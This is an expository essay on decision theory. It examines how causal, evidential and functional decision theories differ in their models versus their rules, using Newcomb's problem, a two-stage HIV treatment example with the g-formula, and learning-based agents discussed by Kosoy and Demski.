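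A small world can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose the host thinks rain and dry weather are equally probable. A ticket for an open-air concert is worth 10 to her if it is dry and 5 if it is wet. She prefers "a ticket if it is dry", which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, to "a ticket if it is wet", which is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A modeller who treats "a ticket" as a single outcome will conclude that she gives dry weather a probability of 2/3 and rain a probability of 1/3. All her preferences about tickets will be consistent with this conclusion.

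If the modeller then applies these probabilities to her party, the outdoor party is worth 6.67 and she should choose it, but with her actual probabilities it is worth 5 and she should stay indoors. As with the investor and her broker, we can't tell from preferences alone how likely a state is and how much its outcomes matter. Savage thought a small world of this kind was unlikely to mislead people, but he found it hard to give a usable test for one.

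The statistician Glenn Shafer took the difficulty more seriously in *Savage Revisited* (1986). He argued that people don't usually have ready-made preferences for Savage's axioms to describe. They construct their preferences when they face a decision, and may construct different ones if they consider it in more detail. On this view, the host may have no settled preferences about the grand world for the small world to agree with. A calculation of expected utility is then one argument for a choice, and its strength depends on the evidence for its numbers.

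In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce treats preferences in a small world as estimates of what the agent would prefer if she considered everything relevant. She can reasonably stop adding detail when she is confident that more of it wouldn't change her choice. Joyce also wants the value of an act to be *partition invariant*, meaning that it doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the states. Let *P*ₐ(*s*) be the probability of state *s* on the supposition that she performs act *a*, and let *V* be the value of an act or of an act together with a state. The formula is

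*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) × *V*(*a* and *s*).

Suppose the host gives dry weather a probability of 0.5 and an outdoor party in dry weather a value of 10. She then divides dry weather into sunny, with a probability of 0.3, and overcast, with a probability of 0.2, and values the party at 12 in sunshine and 7 under cloud. The two-state calculation gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the three-state calculation gives 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 = 5. They agree because 10 is the average of 12 and 7, weighted by how likely sun and cloud are if it is dry.

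Partition invariance blocks the trick with the lists of weather, because splitting dry weather divides its probability without increasing it. But it doesn't help a host who has no probability for dry weather to begin with. Nor does it show whether the value of 10 was right. If thinking about overcast weather makes her realize that the party would be worth only 2 under cloud, then her first estimate was wrong, and the outdoor party is worth 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, not 5.

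Decision analysts use a similar standard for when to stop refining a model. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a *requisite* model, one that is sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. In one case, a company's board had to choose between an old product and a new, safer one. The model favoured the new product, and would have favoured the old one only if three of its figures changed together. No member of the board believed all three changes, so the board approved the new product without agreeing on every number. Like Joyce's test, this standard applies to a model that somebody has already built.

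### Starting from what the client says

In *On the concept of decision aiding process* (2003), the decision analyst Alexis Tsoukiàs starts with a client who has a concern and an analyst who knows formal methods, and lists four things they produce together. The first is a representation of the *problem situation*, which records who has a problem, why it is a problem, who decides and who will bear the consequences. The others are a *problem formulation*, an *evaluation model* and a final recommendation.

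The problem formulation contains the possible actions, the points of view from which to judge them, and a *problem statement*, which specifies what to do with the set of actions (such as choosing one or ranking them all). For example, a client wants to buy new buses to improve a service. The analyst could propose choosing one supplier, one offer, or a combination of offers. Suppose one supplier makes the best minibuses and another the best double-deckers. Only the last formulation allows the client to buy some of each, and no decision rule can select that purchase from a model that leaves it out.

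Ordinary questions can exclude options just as easily. Tsoukiàs points out that someone who asks "where to go this night?" has ruled out staying at home, and someone who asks whom to meet has ruled out being alone. He distinguishes a *prescriptive* analyst, who tries to discover values that the client already has, from a *constructive* one, who helps the client build them. He compares the first to a physician diagnosing a patient and the second to a designer developing a product with a customer. The constructive approach is close to Shafer's view of how people decide. An analyst who takes it can't check a formulation against preferences the client had before they talked. Tsoukiàs instead requires that the client accept the formulation as her own interpretation and that the analyst consider it correct and meaningful.

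Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, divide the route from the client's words to a method's input into stages. They illustrate them with a client who wants to cover a city with as few facilities as possible:

- *Ground information* is what the client says, together with facts such as the map of the city's districts.
- *Learning protocols* are procedures for finding preferences in what she says. Here they reveal that she cares about two things, coverage and the number of openings.
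- *Primitives* are the formal information that she must commit herself to. A plan is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each district that gets a facility. One plan is at least as good as another for coverage if it covers at least as many districts, and at least as good for openings if it opens no more facilities.
- *Modelling tools* turn these comparisons into functions that count covered districts and openings.
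- The *input* is the finished problem that an algorithm can solve.

Let *xⱼ* be 1 if district *j* gets a facility and 0 otherwise, and let *γ*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if a facility in *j* covers district *i*. The input is then:

minimize Σⱼ *xⱼ*, subject to Σⱼ *γ*(*i*, *j*) *xⱼ* ≥ 1 for every district *i*.

Coverage is a condition every plan must meet because the client said any solution had to cover the city. If she had said only that she wanted good coverage, the analyst would have had to ask how much coverage she would give up to use one fewer facility.

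The example assumes that a facility covers the "adjacent" districts, but doesn't make clear whether it also covers its own. Suppose a city has five districts in a row. If a facility covers its own district and its neighbours, two are enough, in the second and fourth districts. If it covers only its neighbours, the city needs three, in the second, third and fourth. The algorithm would solve either problem correctly, so only someone who knows what the facilities do can tell if the model describes the wrong one.

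In a shorter version of the paper, Colorni and Tsoukiàs show how one sentence can support two sets of primitives. A client who bets on horse races says that horse *x* is better than horse *y*. He could mean that *x* is better whatever the jockey and weather for each horse, or only that *x* is better when both horses have the same jockey and weather. With three jockeys and two kinds of weather, each horse can run under six combinations, so the first reading gives 36 comparisons between *x* and *y* and the second gives six. If Paul is riding *x* and John is riding *y*, we can tell which horse the client prefers only on the first reading.

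The analyst can resolve this by asking the client. Learning protocols therefore do draw on ordinary language, but they use more than the original description. The analyst adds to the background knowledge *k* by asking questions that depend on what the client has already said. This part of the method doesn't work on a written story if the author can't be asked.

The primitives also limit which decision rule the analyst can use. Colorni and Tsoukiàs say that if the primitives don't support a probability distribution, the analyst should look for a method that doesn't need one. The photographer then wouldn't have to invent equal probabilities just because his chosen rule requires numbers. The analyst might ask him which act he prefers under each scenario. He would fly if Roberts were in Paris and stay if she were in either American city. These answers are a sound record of his preferences, but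 they don't yet determine what he should do.

Suppose the woman in Newcomb's problem consults such an analyst. She says she wants as much money as possible and can take one box or both. If the analyst offers the scenarios "the box is full" and "the box is empty", she gets more by taking both boxes in either scenario, so the analyst can recommend two-boxing without any probabilities. If the scenarios are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither act dominates, so the recommendation depends on how likely each scenario is. Colorni and Tsoukiàs want the analyst to agree with the client on the sets that her preferences apply to. But a client who hasn't decided between one box and two could agree to either pair of scenarios.

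## Whether rival theories differ in the rule or in the model

Drawing a causal graph commits an author to more than describing a pair of scenarios does, because each arrow is a claim about what influences what. CDT's rule would give the client and the analyst a definite answer to Newcomb's problem if they could agree on a graph for it. But writers have drawn at least four, and the answer depends on the choice of graph.

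### Four graphs for Newcomb's problem

In all four graphs, the prediction settles what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together settle the payoff. The graphs differ in what connects the act with the prediction:

- *Fixed prediction*: nothing connects them.
- *Shared cause*: the woman's predisposition has arrows to both.
- *Arrow to the prediction*: an arrow runs from the act to the prediction.
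- *Logical node*: the output of her decision function has arrows to both.

To apply CDT's rule, we intervene on the act. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full when nothing we set affects the prediction. The last two rows of the table use the same graph but set different nodes:

| Graph | Box full if "one box" | Box full if "both boxes" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prediction | *p* | *p* | both boxes |
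| Shared cause | *p* | *p* | both boxes |
| Arrow to the prediction | 0.99 | 0.01 | one box |
| Logical node, setting the act | *p* | *p* | both boxes |
| Logical node, setting the output | 0.99 | 0.01 | one box |

An onlooker can use the shared-cause graph to explain the predictor's success, but intervening on the act leaves the act and the prediction unconnected, as they are in the fixed-prediction graph.

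The shared-cause graph and the logical-node graph have the same arrows and differ only in the name of the top node. If a rule's output can't depend on the names of nodes, the arrows alone can't explain why CDT and FDT disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the disagreement to the rules, which set different nodes. We could equally well mark one node in the model as the one the agent sets, and give both theories the rule "set the marked node and maximize expected utility". CDT and FDT would then have the same rule *r* but different models *m*.

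The arrow from the act to the prediction seems the least plausible of the four connections because it points backwards in time. But a participant in the 2013 LessWrong discussion thought that causal theorists who take both boxes have built the wrong graph from the problem description. The participant's example was an office worker who wakes at a random time in a dark bedroom without a clock. He has always gone back to sleep when he woke before 7 and got up when he woke after 7. His boss's alarm rings at 7, and he counts as late only if he arrives after his boss.

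Here the time influences when both men get up, just as the predisposition in Newcomb's problem influences both the act and the prediction. Staying in bed would be evidence that it is still before 7 and that the boss is asleep. So if EDT recommends one-boxing on the shared-cause graph, the same calculation will keep the office worker in bed. The participant concluded that the two problems need different graphs, and that everything strange about Newcomb's problem is therefore in how its graph is drawn. CDT recommends getting up if the time is a common cause, and one-boxing if there is an arrow from the choice to the prediction.

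The participant defended the backward arrow by claiming that perfect prediction is functionally equivalent to backward causation. The claim is harder to believe of an imperfect predictor. A friend who guesses right 60% of the time probably just knows the woman well. But if we draw the arrow for the friend too, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing there as well.

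Some statements of CDT exclude the backward arrow from the start. In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky describes the theory as an instruction to imagine the universe as it is when the agent acts, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forwards. An agent who follows this instruction can't treat a past prediction as downstream of her act. But the instruction is about how to build the model, so anyone who makes it part of CDT includes part of *m* in the theory.

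### Spohn's missing variable

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues, without appealing to backward causation, that causal theorists should take one box. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976 and still accepts CDT. In his view, the usual graph omits a variable for the *decision*, which is distinct from the act that carries it out.

He introduces it with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and the reward depends only on its reading. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could genuinely intend to drink.

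A graph with only the act and the scan supports this pessimism, because drinking at noon doesn't affect what the scanner found at midnight. Spohn adds a node for the decision, with arrows to the scan and the drinking. On his view, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Deciding before midnight to drink brings you $10,000 and a few bad hours, which is better than neither. At noon you drink without reconsidering.

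Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells had already drawn a graph with a separate decision node. In that graph, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. By the reasoning of Eells's tickle defence, someone who knows her own beliefs and desires should then take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision the common cause, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then makes it likely that the box is full.

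He calls a graph with decision nodes *reflexive*, and he needs a way to turn it back into an ordinary graph of only acts and events. When we delete a common cause from a graph, its two effects remain correlated, so we normally draw an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem this arrow would run from the prediction to the act. CDT's rule removes all arrows into the act, including this one, so two-boxing would be better again.

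Spohn therefore stipulates that the new arrow runs from the act to the prediction, whichever comes first. He calls it a "shadow arrow", left over from the common cause that we deleted, and it doesn't stand for backward causation. His reason is that the timing of a decision's side effects shouldn't matter. Without the stipulation, a side effect would influence the recommendation if it occurred after the act but not if it occurred before.

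The result is the graph with an arrow to the prediction, and CDT's ordinary rule now recommends taking one box. Spohn says that he has stayed within CDT, because every arrow in the reflexive graph is an ordinary causal arrow. He still rejects evidential reasoning in other cases. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would advise a person who has the desire to go ahead and smoke. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, since a rational person would then avoid having the desire.

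The standard causal answer, as Spohn reports it, is that two-boxing still dominates because the act can't influence the prediction, and that if one-boxers end up richer, it is because the predictor rewards irrationality. Spohn once accepted this explanation of their wealth but now finds it self-pitying. The reflexive graph itself also faces an objection. As the story is usually told, the woman deliberates and decides while she stands in front of the boxes, after the prediction has been made, so her decision can't cause the prediction.

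Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one box all along, even if she starts deliberating only then. People have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question, and someone who reflects on a choice often finds that she had already made it. The predictor could have noticed her consistent rationality and predicted one-boxing from that. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't think it affects the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision.

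I think the weakness is serious. A causal theorist can agree that a woman who decides before the prediction should decide to take one box, since that decision would help to fill it. This leaves open what a woman should do if she reaches the boxes without having decided. The person whose desire to smoke causes cancer is in a similar position. Once she has the desire, not smoking won't undo the harm.

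Spohn's reflexive graph also has the same arrows as the shared-cause and logical-node graphs. Two-boxing is better if we set the act, which removes the arrow from the decision, while one-boxing is better if we set the decision. Spohn uses his rule for deleting the decision node to place this difference in *m*, and leaves *r* unchanged. Someone who thinks the agent sets only her act will say he has changed the theory.

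### Who gets the treatment

Newcomb's problem is strange enough that people may distrust their judgement about its graph. Shpitser's main example against EDT was an ordinary medical decision about whether to give a patient with HIV a combination of drugs called HAART. Doctors tend to give the drugs to people who are already very ill, so patients who receive them die more often than those who don't, even if the drugs save lives.

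Suppose the records cover 2,000 patients, half of them severe cases:

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Treated patients have a lower death rate among the severe cases and among the mild ones, but a higher death rate overall. Most treated patients were severe cases to begin with, and severity is the confounder.

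To estimate the death rate if doctors treated everyone, we weight the death rates of treated patients by how common each kind of case is in the whole group, which gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. The same weights applied to the death rates of untreated patients give 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% for treating nobody. The raw figure of 33% comes from weighting the treated patients' death rates by how common each kind of case is among the treated, which gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%. The 22.5% and 33% calculations differ only in their weights, like the formulas for EDT and CDT with a hidden state.

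An agent who applied EDT to the bottom row alone would withhold the drugs, but few supporters of EDT would use only that row. If the doctor knows how ill her patient is, she can condition on that too, and treatment is then better in either case. This fix is harder to make in Shpitser's own version of the example.

### Two rounds of treatment

In his version, doctors choose at random who gets a first round of treatment. They then measure each patient's health and use the result to decide who gets a second round. A patient's underlying health, which nobody observes, affects both the measurement and the chance of survival.

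Suppose again that there are 2,000 patients, and that half of them get the first round. Half of each group are robust: they always test well and always survive. The other half are frail, and their risk of dying is 60% with no treatment, 40% with one round and 20% with two. Frail patients test poorly unless the first round improves their result, which it does for half of those who get it. The doctors then give the second round to 90% of the patients who test poorly and 10% of those who test well. For patients treated twice and patients never treated, the records show:

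| | Tested well | Tested poorly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated twice | 5 of 75 died | 45 of 225 died | 50 of 300 (17%) |
| Never treated | 0 of 450 died | 30 of 50 died | 30 of 500 (6%) |

By construction, 10% of patients would die if everyone were treated twice, and 30% would die if nobody were treated. Treating twice looks worse than not treating in the last column because the doctors gave the second round mostly to frail patients.

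Comparing patients with the same test result doesn't solve the problem. Among patients who tested well, 7% of those treated twice died and none of the untreated did, so the drugs seem harmful. But the first round allowed some frail patients to test well, while all the untreated patients who tested well were robust. The test result depends on both the first round and underlying health, and conditioning on a common effect of two things can create a correlation between them. If the test measured something that helped patients survive, conditioning on it would also hide part of the first round's benefit.

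Weighting the results as we did for severity also fails. Of all 2,000 patients, 62.5% tested well, and using that weight for both rows gives death rates of about 12% and 22.5%. These rates correctly show a benefit, but only about half its true size, because this method ignores the first round's effect on the tests.

The *g-formula* gives the right answer. Write *a*₀ and *a*₁ for the two treatment choices and *l* for the test result. Then

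*P*(death | do(*a*₀), do(*a*₁)) = Σₗ *P*(*l* | *a*₀) × *P*(death | *a*₀, *l*, *a*₁).

The weights are now the probabilities of each test result *given the first treatment choice*. With the first round, 75% of patients test well, so treating everyone twice gives 0.75 × 5/75 + 0.25 × 45/225 = 10%. Without it, 50% test well, so treating nobody gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30/50 = 30%.

To get the formula from the graph, we write the joint probability of all the variables as a product of each variable's probability given the variables with arrows into it. Because the agent will now set the two treatment choices, we delete their factors and keep the rest. Spohn uses the same procedure, which Pearl calls truncated factorization. Shpitser described the g-formula as simply the link between interventions and observational data.

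As Shpitser understood EDT, an agent should give both rounds if and only if patients treated twice died less often than patients never treated. In these records, 17% of patients treated twice died, compared with 6% of those never treated, so the agent would withhold the drugs. Shpitser said that EDT has only the joint distribution of what was observed, and that nothing in a textbook definition allows it to refer to confounders, causes or interventions.

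The defender of EDT answered by splitting the problem into two decisions. An EDT agent making the second choice knows the test result, and nothing else influences that choice, so conditioning on the choice is the same as intervening on it. The same is true of the first choice, which nothing influences. With our figures, the second round never increases the death rate among patients with the same first choice and test result, so we can suppose that the agent gives it to everyone. Knowing this, the agent making the first choice expects 10% of patients to die if they get the first round and 20% if they don't. It therefore gives the first round, and its figures agree with the g-formula.

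This is the right answer, but the defender reached it by assuming that only the test result influences the second choice. Shpitser objected that a theory becomes a causal decision theory if it uses causal knowledge in this way.

### One distribution, two graphs

His more general charge was that EDT lacks "a rich enough input language" to tell when its input is garbage. He compared two graphs:

*a* → *b* → *c*  and  *a* ← *b* ← *c*

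In both graphs, *a* and *c* are correlated but become independent once we know *b*. Any joint distribution that fits one graph also fits the other, so we can't distinguish them by observation alone.

For example, suppose *a* and *not-a* are equally common. The probability of *b* is 0.9 given *a* and 0.1 given *not-a*, and the probability of *c* is 0.8 given *b* and 0.2 given *not-b*. The probability of *c* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 given *a* and 0.26 given *not-a*. If the arrows run from *a* to *c*, these are also the probabilities after an intervention on *a*. If they run from *c* to *a*, the intervention leaves the probability of *c* at 0.5.

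Suppose *a* is an act worth 10 to the agent and *c* is an illness worth −100. On the first graph, doing *a* has an expected value of 10 − 74 = −64 and not doing it has −26, so CDT recommends against *a*. On the second, the values are 10 − 50 = −40 and −50, so CDT recommends *a*. EDT, applied to the recorded distribution, gives −64 and −26 on both graphs.

The HIV table also fits two graphs, because we can't tell from its numbers whether severity came before or after treatment. We have assumed that "severe" describes the patient before treatment. Suppose instead that patients are alike at the start, doctors choose at random whom to treat, and "severe" refers to a complication that the drugs often cause. The same table then shows that the drugs kill people, and the raw figures of 33% and 20% are the ones to use, because adjusting for severity would hide the main way the drugs do harm.

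In the earlier exchange, the defender accused critics of giving EDT "factually wrong" distributions. Shpitser replied that the distribution over *a*, *b* and *c* isn't factually wrong, because the correct graph implies it. The wrong graph implies the same distribution. An agent could use further causal information to choose the right answer, but in his view it would then no longer be using EDT.

### Past patients and the present one

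The defender agreed that a user of EDT has to know something about causes, but thought Shpitser was describing the wrong input. EDT needs a probabilistic model of the agent's *own* situation, which may differ from a record of what other people did. In the example with *a* ← *b* ← *c*, *b* influenced whether the people in the record did *a*. If *b* has no influence on an agent who chooses by comparing expected utilities, her doing *a* is no evidence about *b* or *c*. The probability of *c* is 0.5 whatever she does, and EDT recommends *a*. The two graphs therefore give EDT different inputs, although they fit the same records.

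Another participant had imagined a lesion that makes everyone who has it jump into an active volcano, while nobody else jumps. The defender replied that these people must choose by some rule like "jump if you have the lesion". Someone who chooses by EDT isn't following that rule, so the defender thought it would be silly to assume that her choice is correlated with the lesion in the same way.

Another forum writer argued that if everyone in the smoking lesion story applies EDT to the records and nobody knows whether they have the lesion, then nobody smokes, so the records show no correlation between smoking and the lesion. The writer compared the usual EDT argument to throwing away expensive things because people who do so tend to be rich.

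A critic in the 2013 discussion thought this defence would also justify a bad inference. Suppose that everyone known to have fallen off a cliff was drunk, and that none of them used EDT when deciding to drink. By the same reasoning, an EDT agent could wrongly conclude that drinking near cliffs is safe for it. The critic's explanation was that the agent may discount the link between smoking and cancer, but not the one between drinking and death, because the graphs are different. The lesion causes both smoking and cancer, whereas drinking leads to falling, which leads to death. But the two graphs can have the same joint distribution, so a user of EDT can't tell them apart from that distribution.

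I think both sides are right about different functions. EDT's rule *r* takes a distribution and doesn't need a graph, but the defender's model construction *m* needs causal knowledge to work out which correlations in the records will still hold when this agent chooses. Shpitser was judging a complete procedure whose *m* copies the frequencies from the records, and that procedure does give terrible advice. The critic described the defender's version of EDT as the second half of CDT: use a causal model to work out the distribution after an intervention, then condition on the act.

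That description fits the medical cases better than it fits Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the defender kept the correlation between the act and the woman's earlier predisposition, because the predictor responds to whatever decision method she uses. On the same graph, EDT then yields one-boxing and CDT's rule yields two-boxing, so the two theories still differ. But the defender needs a principle for keeping the correlation with the prediction while discarding the one with the lesion. A natural candidate is to keep a correlation if the thing correlated with the act depends on how the agent decides, and that is a causal principle, or close to one.

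### Leaving the computer alone

In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) argues that the debate has content only if there are limits on how supporters of EDT may get their probabilities. Without limits, they could give cancer the same probability *given* smoking as a causal theorist gives it under an *intervention* on smoking. EDT would then give the same verdict as CDT in every case. In this report's terms, whether the two rules disagree in any example depends on what we allow in *m*.

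Many supporters of EDT accept a limited amount of causal reasoning by conditioning on confounders, as the doctor does when she takes severity into account. Vassend argues that this isn't enough, using cases that contain no confounder at all. Suppose a computer works well except for an occasional freeze, there is no repair shop nearby, and the owner knows nothing about repairs. She should leave it alone. She can justify this without precise probabilities, by relying on two claims:

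1. Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Trying to repair it will lower that probability.

A small model makes both claims true under CDT. A hidden part of the system has two equally probable settings, and the system works exactly when a second part matches the hidden one, which normally happens 90% of the time. If the owner forces the second part into either position, she breaks its connection with the hidden part, so the two match only half the time and the system works with probability 0.5. If she leaves the system alone, the graph and all its probabilities stay the same, so it works with probability 0.9.

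Vassend states the first claim in EDT's terms by setting the probability that the system works, given that she leaves it alone, equal to the unconditional probability that it works. But an unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each act is. If there is a 20% chance that she will interfere, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving the computer alone then *raises* the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, so the first claim is false. We can't fix this by conditioning on a confounder, because there isn't one.

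The proof requires only that people's other probabilities be consistent with some distribution over their own acts, not that they assign probabilities to those acts. For instance, a student can't reasonably think that she has a 20% chance of passing if she studies, a 20% chance if she doesn't, and a 90% chance overall. The distribution must also give interfering a nonzero probability. If it gives leaving the computer alone a probability of 1, the average is exactly 0.9 and both claims hold. This exception doesn't help EDT much, because someone who is certain that she won't interfere has nothing left to decide.

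Vassend acknowledges that EDT can still recommend the right act. Its supporters could use one probability distribution for the undisturbed system and another for the system with the agent involved, or they could accept that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. He replies that the distinction between the two distributions is most naturally understood as causal. He also thinks the owner's unconditional probability should come from her experience of how the computer has behaved.

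But her experience is of a computer that nobody was trying to repair, so it seems to be better evidence for the probability that the computer works *given* that she leaves it alone. A supporter of EDT can use 0.9 for that and 0.82 for her overall expectation, and recommend leaving the computer alone. So EDT doesn't get the example wrong, but the example does show that EDT has no simple way to express the thought "this act makes no difference", which people often rely on when they have no exact numbers. This is a more modest version of Shpitser's complaint about the input language.

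### Supposing what is impossible

FDT has a similar gap in how it handles suppositions. To evaluate one-boxing, an agent supposes that the decision function outputs "one box". If the function in fact outputs "both boxes", the agent is supposing something mathematically impossible, because the function is a mathematical object. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. They had flagged this as an open problem, but he gives three reasons to doubt that it has a straightforward solution.

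Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions when they prove a statement by deriving a contradiction from its denial, but every statement follows from such a supposition. If the function in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The proof-searching algorithm failed for the same reason when the agent was a single line of code.

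Another problem is that the revised beliefs may be incoherent. An agent who supposes that the function has a different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But arithmetic and the function's definition together imply its actual output. The agent would be certain of the premises and certain that their conclusion is false, so her degrees of belief would no longer form a probability distribution.

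The graph with a logical node seems to avoid this, because setting a node always produces a coherent distribution over the graph's variables. The distribution is coherent only because the modeller has left out the arithmetic that fixes the function's output. That may be a sensible simplification, but FDT's rule doesn't specify which mathematical facts to leave out.

Schwarz's remaining worry is about what else changes when an agent supposes that FDT's output is different. Say FDT actually gives one output for Newcomb's problem and another for a second problem. When the agent supposes that the first output is different, should she hold the second fixed? If she doesn't, she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

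Schwarz illustrates a related difficulty with a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make his life miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so the graph has arrows from the function's output to both his father's choice and his own. If the output were "no children", he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. A CDT agent would take his existence as settled and remain childless. Schwarz thinks the FDT agent has a much worse life as a result. A modeller could avoid the verdict by leaving out the arrow to the father's choice, but FDT recommends one-boxing because of the same kind of arrow to the prediction.

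He also asks whether FDT has a new rule. Many versions of CDT evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if they accept this rule and differ only in thinking that the woman would find a million dollars if she took one box. FDT would then be a special case of CDT with an unusual view about what would happen, and the two theories would disagree only about the model.

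Schwarz doesn't think this interpretation can be right in general, because of the blackmail story. FDT recommends that Donald refuse to pay because refusal would make Stormy unlikely to blackmail him. The benefit comes from situations in which he isn't threatened and so never actually refuses. No view about what would happen if he refused can include those situations. Schwarz suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and only discuss what would happen if FDT had a different output. On this version, FDT does have its own rule.

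CDT also relies on suppositions, and its supporters haven't agreed on how they work. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz says that he is generally happy with CDT and sure that two-boxing is right, but worries about how to spell the theory out exactly. Loosely, an agent should compare how good the world would be, on average, if she chose each act. The average uses her degrees of belief on the supposition that she chooses that act, so the theory is incomplete without an account of that supposition.

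In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers agents who already know something about the consequences of their choice. He argues that some of the apparent problems for CDT in these cases are actually problems for our theories of supposition. This defends CDT if CDT is only a rule that takes suppositional probabilities as given, but someone who thinks CDT should also supply those probabilities will still count the problems against it.

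## Whether building the model can be separated from choosing

A defender who treats CDT as only a rule assumes that an agent can get its model before applying the rule. Vanessa Kosoy rejected this assumption in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She thought that academic philosophers and the researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, were all wrong to separate learning a model of the world from deciding with it, ignore the learning, and assume that the model has a particular shape, such as a causal graph. She objected that a type of model "is only meaningful if it comes with an algorithm" for learning models of that type.

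Kosoy's claim goes further than the complaint that *m* is missing. People who want to keep model construction and choice in separate modules can accept that somebody has to write both. But if Kosoy is right, nobody can explain what an arrow in a graph means without explaining what evidence would lead the agent to draw it.

### Learning what the predictor does

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is reliable by stipulation. Kosoy asked how an agent could come to believe this, since realistic agents have to learn everything they know. Learning normally takes a series of trials, so she imagined an agent that faces the two boxes repeatedly. She claimed that any *reinforcement learning* algorithm (one that learns by trial and error which acts bring more reward) would end up taking one box because that gets it the money.

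Kosoy thought that such an algorithm resembles CDT, because its model treats the agent's acts as uncaused. But the causal relationships it learns aren't physical. After enough rounds, the agent believes that taking one box makes the million appear. It has in effect drawn the graph with an arrow from the act to the prediction, and CDT's rule recommends one-boxing on that graph. This fits the formula *r* ∘ *m* quite well, with a learning algorithm as *m*, so the example doesn't show that *m* and *r* are inseparable.

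Kosoy's next example, a repeated version of *XOR blackmail*, supports the stronger claim better. XOR blackmail has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's scandal story but involves termites. Her agent uses *incomplete models*, hypotheses that specify some things and leave others open. It judges each plan by what a hypothesis guarantees, so it assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

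We can apply her reasoning to the scandal, which has a 0.4% chance of costing the agent $150 million. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent observes:

- *The scandal is independent*: it happens 0.4% of the time, whether or not a request arrives and whether or not the agent pays. An agent that refuses to pay is guaranteed an average loss of no more than $0.6 million.
- *Paying prevents the scandal*: if a request arrives and the agent pays, there is no scandal. This leaves open whether a request will arrive. In the worst case none does and the scandal happens, so the guarantee is only that the agent loses no more than $150 million.

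The first hypothesis offers the better guarantee, so the agent learns to refuse. EDT and CDT, as usually defined, could not use either hypothesis, because neither gives a probability that a request will arrive. The type of model and the rule for choosing therefore have to be specified together.

This approach fails in *counterfactual mugging*, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn this from experience, since the payment depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. If the agent could commit publicly before the toss, it could observe how the predictor treats each commitment, and her method would work again.

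### Demski's replies

Abram Demski agreed that theorists shouldn't separate learning from decision theory, but he questioned how much Kosoy's method could solve. He worried that an agent would make stupid commitments before it had learned enough, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire. She also wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to handle counterfactual mugging.

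Most of their exchange was about a predictor that is much slower than the agent. Kosoy said that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will discover that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. Demski replied that an impatient agent might still take both boxes. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box now costs $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 to the next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at *γ* dollars now, two-boxing is better only when 1,000,000*γ* is less than 1,000, which means *γ* is below 0.001. Kosoy thought that such an agent should take both boxes, because it really prefers the short-term gain.

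Demski thought the failure came from something other than impatience. If the agent knows this is its last encounter with a predictor, one-boxing can't improve any later round, so it takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, and the agent does worse than one that would predictably take one box. This shows a weakness in Kosoy's treatment of Newcomb's problem. Even a committed causal theorist has an ordinary reason to take one box when the problem repeats, if doing so trains the predictor, but the woman in the original story has no later rounds.

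Demski then imagined giving both the agent and the predictor time to think before the first round. The predictor could use this time to learn from similar, simpler problems, and so be right the first time. Kosoy asked how the *agent* would know that. The agent might meet many predictors one after another, but then it would again learn a model in which one-boxing causes them to fill the box. Demski suggested that the agent could also use the time to practise on smaller problems, and find that it does better by deciding early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning.

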